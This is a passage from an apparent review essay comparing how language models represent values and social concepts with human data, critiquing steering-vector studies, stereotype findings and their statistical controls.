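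### Twenty values and seven kinds of vector

The study covers 20 values, the 19 in Schwartz's refined theory plus "objectivity", the pursuit of truth and rationality. For each value, the researchers collected questions with two answers, one that expresses the value and one that is neutral. Nearly all the questions came from a public collection of arguments that people had labelled with values. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting reason as the answer that expresses the value. A Gemma model wrote the neutral answer.

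Four of the methods start from the difference between the neutral and aligned answers. The simplest, CAA (contrastive activation addition), subtracts the average activity on the neutral answers from the average on the aligned ones. SAS does this with the features of a sparse autoencoder, SphericalSteer rotates the activity towards the CAA direction, and ODESteer moves the activity in small steps towards the aligned answers. The other three, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, look for a change in activity that makes the model favour the aligned answer.

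The researchers reduced each method to the average shift it causes in the model's activity, which gave 20 vectors per method. They centred the vectors, calculated the cosine for all 190 pairs and compared these with an evenly spaced circle:

theoretical similarity of values k steps apart = cos(18° × k)

Neighbouring values therefore have a similarity of 0.95, values a quarter of the circle apart have a similarity of 0, and opposite values have a similarity of −1. The table shows the rank correlations between the two sets of similarities. The gains are the percentage-point increases in how often the model chose the aligned answer when steered.

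| Vectors | Qwen3.5 9B, base | Qwen3.5 9B, tuned | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Gain, Qwen base | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activity | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |
| OPT | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| BiPO | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| ODESteer | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| SphericalSteer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
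| CAA | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SAS | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |

The best score is 0.51, for SAS on the base Qwen model. Squaring it gives 0.26, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variation in how the model ranks the pairs.

Raw activity, averaged over aligned answers with nothing subtracted, scores 0.22. In the raw vectors, the cosine similarity between values from the same family is only 0.0009 higher than between values from opposing groups, compared with 0.40 higher for SAS. A large component common to all the answers would produce such a small gap, so some of the rise from 0.22 to 0.51 may come from removing that component.

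### How surprising is 0.51?

Abootorabi and colleagues report a p-value below 10⁻¹³ for the best score. It comes from a standard test that treats the 190 pairs as independent, although they are formed from only 20 vectors. They report no test with shuffled labels.

Dependence between pairs usually makes such p-values far too small, but an evenly spaced circle reduces the problem. Every value has the same set of similarities to the others, so the score can't rise just because one value's vector is unusually close to all the rest. For a target like this with n items, the Pearson correlation averages zero over all shuffles of the labels, and its standard deviation is at most

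√( 2 / (n(n − 3)) )

For 20 values, the standard deviation of the correlation across random shuffles of the labels is at most 0.077, barely more than the 0.073 for 190 independent pairs. The best vectors have a Pearson correlation of 0.506, which is at least 6.6 standard deviations above zero. By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, no more than about 2 per cent of shuffles could score as high, whatever the shape of the distribution. The match is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance labelling, even though the p-value of 10⁻¹³ has no sound basis. For raw activity, the same argument shows only that the p-value is below 0.12.

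A better-than-chance score doesn't show that the values form a circle. As with the ten original values, a model that only split the 20 values into two halves, one mostly about oneself and one mostly about other people and society, would fit the diagram fairly well. Its rank and Pearson correlations with the theoretical matrix would both be 0.55, which is higher than the best score in the study. Real vectors are noisy, and SAS may well capture more than this division, but the score alone doesn't show whether the vectors form a noisy circle or a clean split.

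### What a shuffled circle can rule out

Yeste and Rosso used a control that the steering study lacks. They kept the circle but placed the 19 values around it in a random order. The shuffled circle has the same distances as the real one, so if it works equally well, the benefit comes from some circular structure and not from Schwartz's theory.

Their system was a classifier that detects values in sentences. In one experiment, they penalised it during training for predicting values far around the circle from the correct ones. This reduced its average error around the circle from 0.134 to 0.131 with the values in their true order, and to 0.127 with the order shuffled. Without the shuffled order as a control, the small improvement might have looked like support for the theory.

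A second experiment left the classifier unchanged and adjusted only its final choice of labels, favouring values that are neighbours on the circle and discouraging opposing ones. Sets of labels that fit the theory better received a lower incoherence score. Using the theory's circle reduced the score from 0.563 to 0.548. A shuffled circle left it at 0.563, as did a structure based on which values occur together in the training data. The advantage of the theory's order was significant in all five repetitions.

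That result is weaker than it sounds because the incoherence score measures distances on the true circle, which favors labels adjusted to fit that circle. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that ignores the circle, was 0.2943 for the true order and 0.2935 for the shuffled order, which is not a significant difference. The experiment also concerns a classifier's labels, not the arrangement of its internal vectors.

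The same control would be easy to apply to the steering vectors, by shuffling the 20 values around the theoretical circle. To test for structure beyond the split into two halves, researchers could shuffle values only within each half. The vectors with a single division would score 0.55 on every shuffle, and only a model with the right order inside the halves would score higher on the true order than on the shuffles.

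### Arguments that express several values

The circle could also come from the labelled arguments. Abootorabi and colleagues turned a collection of 9,324 arguments into 25,517 question-and-answer sets, one for each value that an argument expresses, so an argument has at least 2.7 values on average. For example, an argument for a stronger police force might be labelled with both societal security and obedience to rules, which are close together on the circle.

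This overlap can make vectors similar even if the model doesn't relate the values at all. Suppose a model represents two values by directions at right angles, with equal lengths, and a share f of the arguments for each value also expresses the other. The averages are then mixtures of both directions, and their cosine is

2f / (1 + f²)

With an overlap of 30 per cent, the cosine is 0.55. If people tend to label neighbouring values together, part of the circle in the vectors could come from those labels.

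The researchers tested this by favouring arguments with a single label. SAS fell from 0.51 to 0.31 on Qwen and from 0.42 to 0.34 on Llama, while CAA fell from 0.46 to 0.32 on Qwen and from 0.50 to 0.43 on Llama. Raw activity also fell, to 0.12 on Qwen and 0.13 on Llama. Some values had too few single-label arguments, so about half of the selected arguments still had several labels. The selection also changed which arguments represented each value, so overlap may not explain the whole drop. Still, the best score fell substantially when only part of the overlap was removed.

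Two other checks changed the scores less. A fresh sample of 200 examples per value gave 0.45 for SAS and 0.44 for CAA on Qwen. After a model paraphrased every question and answer, the scores were 0.44 and 0.46, so exact wording probably doesn't explain them. Topic still could, because paraphrasing preserves it, and arguments about nature and equality differ in topic from arguments about money and status. The study doesn't include a lexical baseline, which would help measure how much topic contributes.

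### Model size and instruction tuning

Larger models generally fit the circle better. With CAA, the correlation rises from 0.25 to 0.46 as the Qwen3.5 base models grow from 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 as Gemma 3 grows from 1 to 12 billion. General ability isn't the only influence, since the much stronger Gemma 4 31B scores 0.38. Comparisons between families also need care, because CAA on Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.37 in the comparison of families but 0.50 in the comparison of methods, a difference as large as many of those between families.

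Instruction tuning lowered the score for every method on Qwen3.5 9B. Abootorabi and colleagues call this "value geometry drift" and suggest that later training preserves less of the value structure a model learned from text. But Hollowell found that tuning hardly changed the arrangement of emotions in Gemma 2. Tuning might affect values more because developers train assistants to be helpful and harmless and to avoid taking sides. However, the value result comes from one pair of models, and the score for raw activity fell by 0.09 (from 0.22 to 0.13), which is less than the 0.13 gap between the two figures for Llama.

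### Steering one value and measuring the others

OPT made Qwen choose the aligned answer more often by 9.6 percentage points, almost as much as the 10.0 for SAS. Yet its vectors correlate with the circle at only 0.11, which is not significant even by the study's generous test. A vector can therefore promote a value without having a human-like relation to the vectors for other values. OPT can produce any direction that changes the answer, and a space with thousands of dimensions has many of them.

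On Llama, the methods with little value geometry were much worse at steering, with gains of 6.0 to 7.5 points compared with 17.6 to 19.9 for CAA, SphericalSteer and SAS. ODESteer is an exception, with a correlation of 0.31 but a gain of only 6.6. The evidence that steering works equally well without the circle therefore comes mainly from Qwen.

The researchers also steered towards each of the 20 values in turn and measured how often the model chose the answer aligned with each of the other 19, which gave 380 combinations. Some vectors have strong effects on every value and some values are easy to promote, so the researchers subtracted the average for each steered value and for each measured value. The theory predicts that steering towards achievement, for example, will promote power and suppress universalism.

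The effects of the four difference-based methods mostly followed that pattern. The researchers averaged the effects for each number of steps around the circle, then measured how consistently they declined with distance, where 1 means a decline at every step. On Qwen, these methods scored 0.33 to 0.83, while OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer scored 0.08 to 0.20. On Llama, the difference-based methods scored 0.43 to 0.99, and the other three scored below zero.

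Abootorabi and colleagues treat this as independent confirmation, because it measures behaviour and makes no use of the cosines between vectors. The two results are linked by simple arithmetic, however. For a small push, the change in the model's preference between two answers is roughly

change ≈ strength × (v · g)

where v is the steering vector and g is the direction that most favours the aligned answer. If the vectors for achievement and power are nearly the same, they must have nearly the same effect on questions about power. Whatever made the vectors similar, including overlapping labels, would also make their effects similar. The test questions came from the same collection of arguments, so they share that overlap.

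The test does show that the geometry has practical consequences, because developers who steer one value with CAA should expect neighbouring values to move too. It is weaker evidence that the geometry predicts these side effects better than steering strength does. Across 14 combinations of method and model, one measure of the side effects correlated at 0.84 with fit to the circle and at 0.78 with the gain on the steered value. With only 14 observations, that difference could easily be due to chance. The individual effects are also noisy. Each value had about 20 test questions, so one changed answer moves a result by about five percentage points.

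### Six moral foundations

To see whether the findings depend on Schwartz's theory, the researchers repeated the test with moral foundations theory. The version they used divides morality into six basic concerns, or foundations, in two families. Care and equality protect individuals, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity bind groups together. The theory doesn't place the six on a circle or specify which ones conflict, so its only geometric prediction is that foundations in the same family should be more similar to each other than to those in the other family.

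The researchers built vectors from 200 Reddit comments per foundation, each assigned to that foundation by at least three trained annotators. They then subtracted the average cosine between families from the average within families. CAA, SAS and SphericalSteer gave differences of 0.09 to 0.10 on both models, and ODESteer gave about 0.04 to 0.05. OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer ranged from −0.03 to 0.03.

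The result has the predicted direction, but six items, which make only 15 pairs, provide very little evidence. The study reports no p-value, and a shuffled-label test couldn't reach the usual 5 per cent level. There are only 15 ways to choose which two foundations form the smaller family, so even the best possible result would have a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067. The two models processed the same comments, so their agreement adds less evidence than it seems to. The check is better evidence for the difference between the kinds of vector than for a human-like moral geometry.

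### Values a model shows unprompted

A model can express a value because its training made it likely to, or because a prompt told it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They collected 26,334 value-related questions from real conversations with chatbots and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise one of Schwartz's ten original values. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each answer expressed the value. They then computed two vectors for each value, one from the unprompted answers and one from the prompted answers, by subtracting the average activity on answers that did not express the value from the average on answers that did.

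The two vectors for each value overlapped but were not the same. Prompted vectors had an additional component that was similar across all ten values (average cosine 0.48). Adding this component to Llama 3.1 8B made the model far more likely to comply with harmful requests, so it seems to reflect general obedience to instructions. How researchers elicit a value therefore affects what its vector contains. The direction that the two vectors shared most strongly gave a single axis for each value.

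In Qwen2.5 7B, a map of the ten shared axes looked roughly like the Schwartz circle. Han, Lim and colleagues rotated and rescaled the axes to match the circle as closely as possible, then measured the fit with R², where 1 is a perfect match. They compared this fit with two baselines, random directions and shuffled value labels.

| Model | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
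| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.294 | 0.231 | 0.170 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.247 | 0.165 |

In two of the three models, random directions fit the circle almost as well as the value axes. The shared axes do beat shuffled labels in every model, but the last column gives the average of many shuffles, and single shuffles vary widely. For ten points scattered at random on a plane, the chance of an R² of at least x (for x up to one half) is

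2(1 − x)⁸ − (1 − 2x)⁸

The average of such scores is 1/6, or 0.167, almost exactly what the shuffled labels gave. A single random arrangement has about a 12 per cent chance of reaching 0.294 and about a 21 per cent chance of reaching 0.244. None of the three fits would be unusual for such an arrangement.

Grouping the ten values into Schwartz's four broader domains raised R² to between 0.60 and 0.71, but four points are easy to fit to a circle. Random directions scored 0.53 to 0.56, and four points scattered at random would reach 0.71 about 17 per cent of the time. The study's steering results are much stronger. Adding the vectors raised the models' scores on Schwartz's questionnaire, and vectors from English answers also worked in Chinese, Spanish, French and Korean. As with OPT, vectors can promote the right values without giving clear evidence that the values are arranged in a circle.

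### Sorting statements by importance

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, compared models with people rather than with a diagram. They asked 35 people in 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns by importance, with a fixed number of places in each column. Twelve models ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures, and the researchers divided each ranking into the same nine columns.

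The researchers found three typical ways of ranking the statements in the human data. One emphasised empathy and protection, another civic decency, and the third liberty and accountability. They used each statement's position in the three rankings as its coordinates. They then correlated the distances between statements with the corresponding distances for each model. The highest correlation was 0.18, for DeepSeek-V3, and several were slightly negative.

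The human and model geometries measure different things, which weakens the evidence from these scores that models organise values very differently from people. The human geometry comes from differences between typical viewpoints. Zheng and colleagues built each model's geometry from how its rankings varied over ten runs, so two statements are close together if they tend to move up and down together between runs. Much of that variation may be random. A model that always gave the same ranking would have no geometry, even if that ranking exactly matched a human one. Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 32B gave the same ranking every time, so the researchers report their scores as undefined.

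A more direct comparison correlated each model's average ranking with the human viewpoint that matched it best. The correlations were still low, with a median of 0.14 and a maximum of 0.33. This may be partly because the models' rankings depend heavily on the wording of the request. When the researchers paraphrased the instructions for GPT-5.1, its new average ranking correlated with the original at only 0.10 at the lower temperature and 0.30 at the higher one. Two rankings that differ this much cannot both closely match the same human viewpoint.

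Rankings also measure priorities rather than geometry. People who put power first and people who put it last can both fit the Schwartz circle, because the circle describes which values tend to go together. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the priorities of 106 models with those of about 95,000 people in the World Values Survey, using Schwartz's ten values. Most models were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from different average priorities, and the rest from different amounts of variation. A model with such unusual priorities could still arrange the values in a perfect circle.

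### Causal graphs without human data

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, looked instead at which values influence which others. They gave two small models, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, questionnaires covering 17 values and traits. They varied the answers by assigning the models roles, such as an IT maintenance engineer or a clinical molecular geneticist, and by amplifying sparse autoencoder features. A causal discovery algorithm then drew a graph for each model, with arrows from one value to another.

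Each role consisted of a name, a gender, a job and a personality type. Combining the 101 settings (100 roles and one blank) with 25 features gave 2,525 sets of answers per model.

Kang and colleagues checked each graph by steering the model with new roles and questions. In Gemma, 69 per cent of the values that the model's own graph predicted would change did change, compared with 51 per cent for a reference graph based on Schwartz's theory. Values that the reference graph predicted would stay the same changed 60 per cent of the time, more often than the values it predicted would change. They conclude that models' value structures remain "significantly different from human value systems".

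The reference graph contains no human data, however. The researchers created it by asking GPT-4o for causal links based on Schwartz's theory and common sense. The theory describes which values are compatible, not which ones cause others, and the 17 items include "anxiety disorder" and "social cynicism", which are not on Schwartz's circle. Each model's own graph also had the advantage of being based on that model's answers. The study doesn't show whether a graph based on people's answers to the same questionnaires would predict the models better or worse than GPT-4o's.

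### Have models learned the theory from textbooks?

Many textbooks, articles and questionnaires describe Schwartz's theory, and language models were very probably trained on many of these descriptions. GPT-4o had to draw on this knowledge to produce its graph, because the request named the theory without explaining it. A model could therefore reproduce the circle as a learned fact about psychology, much as it can reproduce the periodic table.

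Prompts that name or define the values make this explanation more plausible, because a model might draw on what it learned about the theory in training. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) mapped the ten values using models prompted about values, and describes the results as evidence that models can capture the circle's structure. Han, Lim and colleagues included definitions of the values in their prompts. Abootorabi and colleagues instead used arguments about everyday and political questions, which are less likely to make a model recall the theory.

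A model may also be able to describe a theory without applying it. Yeste and Rosso had Qwen2.5 72B label the values in sentences, first with definitions alone and then with a description of the circle as well. The description lowered the incoherence of the labels from 0.576 to 0.563. If the model had already been using the circle fully, the description should have made little difference. The description also slightly reduced accuracy and raised the average number of labels per sentence from 1.07 to 1.50, so it may have prompted the model to add neighbouring values.

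Ordinary language also carries some of the structure that textbooks describe. *Value Faces* (2026) examined the values that people show in conversations. Ratings of neighbouring values correlated at 0.26 on average and ratings of opposing values at −0.17, with a steady decline in between. Conversations that showed more stimulation, for example, tended to show more hedonism and less conformity. A model trained only on conversations could therefore learn which values go together without reading about Schwartz's theory.

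*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that vectors computed from the text of survey questions can recover the dimensions of a psychological theory of values about as well as people's answers do. This was a difficult test for the method because the theory depends on negative correlations between opposing values. However, psychologists wrote the questions to measure the values in the theory, so the vectors could match it just by capturing what the questions mean.

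Human data sometimes differ from the diagram, as when the border between conformity and tradition is missing, and these differences could help distinguish between the explanations. A model that had memorised the diagram should match it even for these values, while a model that had learned from how people talk and answer should reproduce at least some of the differences. To test this, researchers would need to compare the model's distances with human data and with the diagram for the same values, concentrating on the pairs where the two disagree. A more direct but much more expensive test would be to train one model on text that mentions the theory and another on the same text with those passages removed.

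## Social concepts: traits, groups and other minds

Social concepts include people's traits, the groups they belong to, the situations they share and their mental states. Psychologists have collected millions of ratings of such concepts, so researchers can compare models with human data, whereas most studies of values use a theorist's diagram as the reference. But there is less evidence from inside models here than for emotions or values. One detailed study compares a model's trait vectors with human data. Most work on groups and situations relies on models' answers, and there is hardly any geometric evidence for mental states such as belief and intention.

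### The dimensions people use for one another

Psychologists often describe impressions of people along two dimensions, warmth and competence. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) defines warmth as the intentions someone seems to have, and competence as their apparent ability to act on them. The Stereotype Content Model, which Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, places social groups on the same two dimensions. A group may seem high in one and low in the other.

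Studies often describe how people perceive minds using two dimensions, agency (the ability to make plans and carry them out) and experience (the ability to have sensations and feelings). *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) reports a study in which people rated a social robot as having moderate agency but about as much experience as a dead person. The number of dimensions is unsettled, and *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) lists studies that found one, two or three.

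*Brain-wide representation of social knowledge* describes work by Tamir and colleagues that provides a separate human reference for particular mental states. They scanned people who were thinking about up to 60 states, such as drunkenness and satisfaction. Using RSA, they found that three dimensions explained a significant part of the brain responses: rationality, social impact and valence.

### Personality traits

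Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, used an online quiz in which 3.4 million volunteers rated fictional characters on scales such as cowardly to brave. Two scales count as similar if their average ratings correlate across 2,000 characters. To represent each scale in the model, the researchers had Qwen 2.5 7B act out both ends in everyday situations, then subtracted its average activity for one end from its average for the other.

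Across the 73,920 pairs formed by 385 scales, the two matrices correlated at 0.765. Leaving out pairs of near-synonyms lowered this to 0.708. Matrices from two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.998, so the noise ceiling is close to 1. Since 0.765 squared is 0.59, the model's matrix does not predict about 41 per cent of the variation in the human matrix, and almost all of that variation is stable across raters.

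The method also puts some of the human data into the model's vectors. Qwen often declined to act out unpleasant traits, so the researchers told it to play a character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, "known for being cunning". For each end of a scale, they chose the five characters with the most extreme human ratings. If people rate the same characters as cunning and as manipulative, both vectors will contain the model's activity for those characters, so the vectors will be similar even if the model doesn't relate the two traits. Only 877 characters fill the 3,850 places across the 385 scales, so each appears more than four times on average.

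Geng and colleagues repeated the comparison without character names on 220 scales and found a correlation of 0.635, compared with 0.775 on the same scales with names. The names also made the model act out the traits more clearly, so leaked human data may not explain the whole difference. The lower figure is the safer estimate, but it covers fewer harmful traits, because without names a third of the 54 scales with a harmful end produced too few usable answers for that end.

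General goodness could account for much of the match. The direction of each scale is arbitrary, and reversing one flips the sign of all its correlations. Suppose that, once every scale runs from bad to good, the human correlations have an average of m and a standard deviation of s. If the original directions are random, a model that knows only which end of each scale is better would score

m / √(m² + s²)

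or 0.71 when m and s are equal. Geng and colleagues partly addressed this by removing the first principal component of the trait vectors, which separates knowledgeable and diligent from ignorant and lazy. The correlation was still 0.61. But the second component, which separates warm from cold, remained, and they report no test without both. They also report no lexical baseline, and they tested only one model.

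The two components together account for 59 per cent of the variance and resemble the intellectual and social axes that psychologists found in people's judgments in 1968. To test whether the vectors also work on other text, the researchers gave the model quoted lines from 256 characters it had not played. The resulting trait profiles had a median correlation of 0.33 with people's ratings of the same characters. The significance test shuffled the traits but kept each character paired with its own ratings, so a model that gave every character the same typical profile might also get a significant result. Comparing each profile with a different character's ratings would show how much of the 0.33 is specific to the character.

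### Social situations

In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels* (Santavirta, Wu and colleagues, 2025), people and an OpenAI model rated 468 film stills and 234 short clips on 136 social features, ranging from crying to moral righteousness. Ten people rated each feature of each item. For a typical feature, the model's ratings correlated at 0.74 with the human average, for both stills and clips. One person's ratings correlated less strongly with the average of the others, at 0.59 for stills and 0.66 for clips.

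The model therefore predicts the average rating better than a single person does, but it is still well below the ceiling. The ratings of two groups of five people correlated at 0.75 for stills and 0.81 for clips. By the standard formula for averaged ratings, a model that perfectly captured the view people share would correlate with the ten-person average at about 0.93 for stills and 0.95 for clips. People agreed most on visible features, such as lying down (0.95) and crying (0.93), and least on being compliant (0.41) and ignoring someone (0.27).

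Santavirta and colleagues also correlated the features with one another across scenes and compared the model's matrix with the participants', which gave 0.89 for stills and 0.87 for clips. These matrices describe which features occur together in mostly Hollywood scenes, so a different set of films could change them. The model also rated all the features of a scene in one answer, while each participant rated only six to eight, which could make the model's ratings more consistent with one another than ratings from separate people.

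The "neural" part of the title refers to a less direct comparison. The researchers used the model's ratings to predict the brain activity of 97 people watching film clips, then did the same with human ratings. For a typical feature, the brain maps from the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.92. We would expect similar maps, because both come from the same recordings and the two sets of ratings already agreed. The comparison did not use the model's own activity. *Brain-Aligned Multimodal LLMs for Social and Emotional Understanding of Cartoon Movies* (2026) also relates models' ratings to brain activity, and describes the link as underexplored.

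Garcia and Isik (2025), in *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception*, did compare internal geometry. They showed 245 people three-second clips of two people interacting, three clips at a time, and asked which was the odd one out. For 50 test clips, they compared the similarities derived from people's choices with those in the internal representations of 14 vision models and 22 models that processed one-sentence captions. The table gives the squared rank correlations.

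| Representation | Squared correlation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Best vision model before training on human judgments | 0.124 | 0.35 |
| Best caption model | 0.134 | 0.37 |
| Best vision model after training on human judgments | 0.172 | 0.41 |
| Noise ceiling | 0.213 | 0.46 |

The ceiling is low partly because the human matrix for the test clips comes from only 368 judgments. Each judgment covers three pairs of clips, so there are fewer than two observations per pair. The gap between the first two rows is too small to show that captions are better, but a one-sentence caption evidently captures about as much of the human arrangement as the video models do. The trained model learned from judgments of 200 other clips, so its higher score shows that a model can learn the human arrangement, but is little evidence of whether models acquire it without such training.

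### When the match is a stereotype

For social groups, the human judgments used as the reference may be prejudiced. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked 97 people and three models how society views seven groups, using words for warmth and competence. GPT-3.5 Turbo and LLaMA 2 7B largely reproduced the human layout, with women highest in warmth, men highest in competence, and gay men, lesbians and bisexual people close together in the middle. Gemini 1.5 Flash instead rated groups lower in warmth the more competent it rated them. With only seven groups, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so the layout is weak evidence of a detailed match.

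The question was about society's views, so an accurate answer would describe prejudice without endorsing it. But when Ostrow and Lopez had the models write freely, the texts also presented bisexual and nonbinary people more negatively and focused on their hardships. Earlier research with people linked low ratings on both dimensions to contempt, harassment and neglect. A model with a higher similarity score could therefore be more harmful. *How Do Large Language Models Judge Social Attraction?* (2026) likewise notes that agreeing with people does not show that a model is fair. The models in that study ranked personal profiles much as people did, but separated attractive from unattractive ones more sharply.

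Newer models show a similar structure. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had six models rate 34 regional identities. Regions that a model rated warmer tended to get lower ratings for competence, a trade-off also common in human stereotypes. The correlations ranged from −0.16 (not significant) for GPT-5.4 to −0.56 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

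Models can also invent stereotypes, so a mismatch isn't necessarily an improvement. In *Free-form Association Tasks Reveal Stereotype Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Guilbeault and Goldberg (2026) showed people and two models abstract art and inkblots. Participants either gave their own associations or predicted those of a group, such as Republicans or introverts. A classifier then predicted which of two groups the words belonged to, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

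People's own associations hardly differed between groups, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.2 11B identified the group from them with 46 to 60 per cent accuracy. People's predictions exaggerated the differences, raising accuracy to between 57 and 79 per cent. Accuracy was 71 to 99.9 per cent for the same two models' predictions, and the differences they predicted did not follow the real ones. Each model might classify its own wording more easily, but accuracy was still 71 to 99.6 per cent when each classified the other's predictions.

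### Whose judgments count as human

Liberals and conservatives arrange some social concepts differently, and a model can reproduce either arrangement. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) told Llama 3.1 8B to respond as an American liberal Democrat or as a conservative Republican. Under each instruction, they built directions for 33 contrasts, such as good–bad and soft–hard, and measured where 9,493 common words fell along them.

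With no instruction, a word's position between liberal and conservative had almost no relation to its position between good and bad (correlation 0.02). Words nearer "liberal" tended to be nearer "good" under the liberal instruction (0.75), and words nearer "conservative" tended to be nearer "good" under the conservative one (0.79). Other contrasts also changed. For example, "hard" was closer to "good" and "strong" under the conservative instruction. Most of the geometry stayed the same, with "lawyer" close to "attorney" throughout.

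The changes were similar in eight models. For each pair of contrasts, Kozlowski and colleagues subtracted the similarity under the conservative instruction from the similarity under the liberal one. These differences correlated at 0.84 on average between models. They also correlated at 0.64 with the differences between static word vectors trained on liberal and on conservative texts, so the models seem to draw on real differences in how the two sides write. A score for a model's social geometry is therefore incomplete unless the prompt is reported with it.

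The choice of raters matters in the same way. Suppose two groups of people have matrices that correlate at q, and a researcher averages them with weight w on the first group. If the matrices vary equally, a model that exactly reproduces the first group's matrix would score

[w + (1 − w)q] / √[w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)q]

against the average. With q = 0.5, the score is 0.98 when the first group makes up 80 per cent of the raters and 0.65 when it makes up 20 per cent, although the model is the same. About 70 per cent of Santavirta and colleagues' raters were White, and Garcia and Isik's participants, recruited through a US university, had an average age of 19.5.

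Models may share this skew toward White, educated people. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) reports that models acting as judges tend to agree most with White, college-educated annotators when the prompt gives no demographic information. Describing a different group in the prompt moved the instruction-tuned models closer to some groups' judgments and further from others', with little effect on average. A high score against a mostly White, educated sample could therefore reflect a bias shared by the model and the sample.

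Models also underestimate differences between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared models' estimates with survey answers about 150 everyday scenarios in 90 societies. After correction for sampling noise, the models' estimates varied between societies only 47 to 54 per cent as much as the survey answers did. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) cites earlier findings that several models reproduce American norms and opinions more reliably than those of other countries.

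### Beliefs, intentions and roles

Research on how models handle mental states mostly tests whether they can work out what someone believes. In a typical test, a person doesn't see an object being moved, and the model has to say where that person will look for it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models match people on static tests, but that there is limited evidence that their representations or mechanisms match. Models do represent beliefs separately from reality, and these representations can affect their answers, but the link to planning is brittle and often needs an explicit prompt.

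A model that can track one person's false belief may not arrange belief, doubt, hope and intention as people do. The human data exist, but published tests that compare a model's internal geometry with the three dimensions for mental states are hard to find. Researchers could have a model write stories about the 60 states, as Anthropic did for emotions, and compare the resulting vectors with the brain data. Because valence is one of the three dimensions and could produce a match by itself, they would need to report how well the model matches people on the other two.

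The gap is reversed for social roles, which have detailed model data but no human data for comparison. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models answered questions as 275 characters, from "analyst" to "ghost". Four components explained 70 per cent of the variance among the roles in a Gemma model, compared with eight in Qwen 3 32B and 19 in Llama 3.3 70B. Without people's judgments of the same roles, a small number of dimensions isn't evidence of a match, even if it resembles the psychologists' theories.

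### Abstract and sensory concepts

Many social concepts are abstract, which may make them easier for a system that learns mainly from text. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. Some questions were about properties such as pleasantness and arousal, while others were about how much people experience a thing through each sense or by moving each part of the body. The researchers tested whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. The table shows the number of comparisons in which they found no evidence that the model agreed less.

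| Kind of question | Four models together | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

RSA on the same ratings gave a similar result. For the two OpenAI models, the correlation with people was 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory questions, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for movement. For the two Google models, both gaps were above 0.2. These results compare kinds of question, not kinds of word, since people also rated the pleasantness of concrete things such as flowers. The models are also old. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* mentions a later study in which training a model on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved its performance.

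Models and people don't always agree closely on abstract concepts. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), both listed properties of concepts such as justice and adventure. People consistently drew on bodily experience, emotion and social context, while the models shared a systematically different pattern. When asked for ratings instead, recent models came within about 0.1 of the human correlation. Models may therefore encode which properties matter to people without using them the same way in free responses.

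Mixing abstract and concrete words creates a further confound. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) collected odd-one-out judgments from 40 people on 40 German nouns chosen to vary in concreteness. The resulting similarity matrix correlated at 0.51 and 0.53 with two sets of static word vectors, and at 0.14 to 0.37 with the input vectors of BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. Removing concreteness from the vectors substantially reduced the match, while removing word length or frequency did not. A list that mixed roles such as "nurse" with traits such as "loyalty" could have the same problem, because a model could score well just by separating visible people from abstract qualities.

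## What a match would and would not show

Suppose researchers solved every problem in the earlier sections. They chose items that separate the rival explanations, sampled a wide range of people, and found that a model's arrangement of emotions beat the lexical baseline and matched people's almost up to the noise ceiling. This would establish the first of the four claims in the opening section, that the two matrices correlate, and would be good evidence for the second, that the same features produce both.

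A match wouldn't show that the model uses its concept of fear the way people use theirs, or that it is ever afraid. It might not even show that the concept means what people mean by fear. Philosophers were arguing about that last point in the 1990s, in relation to much smaller neural networks.

### Meaning as position in a space

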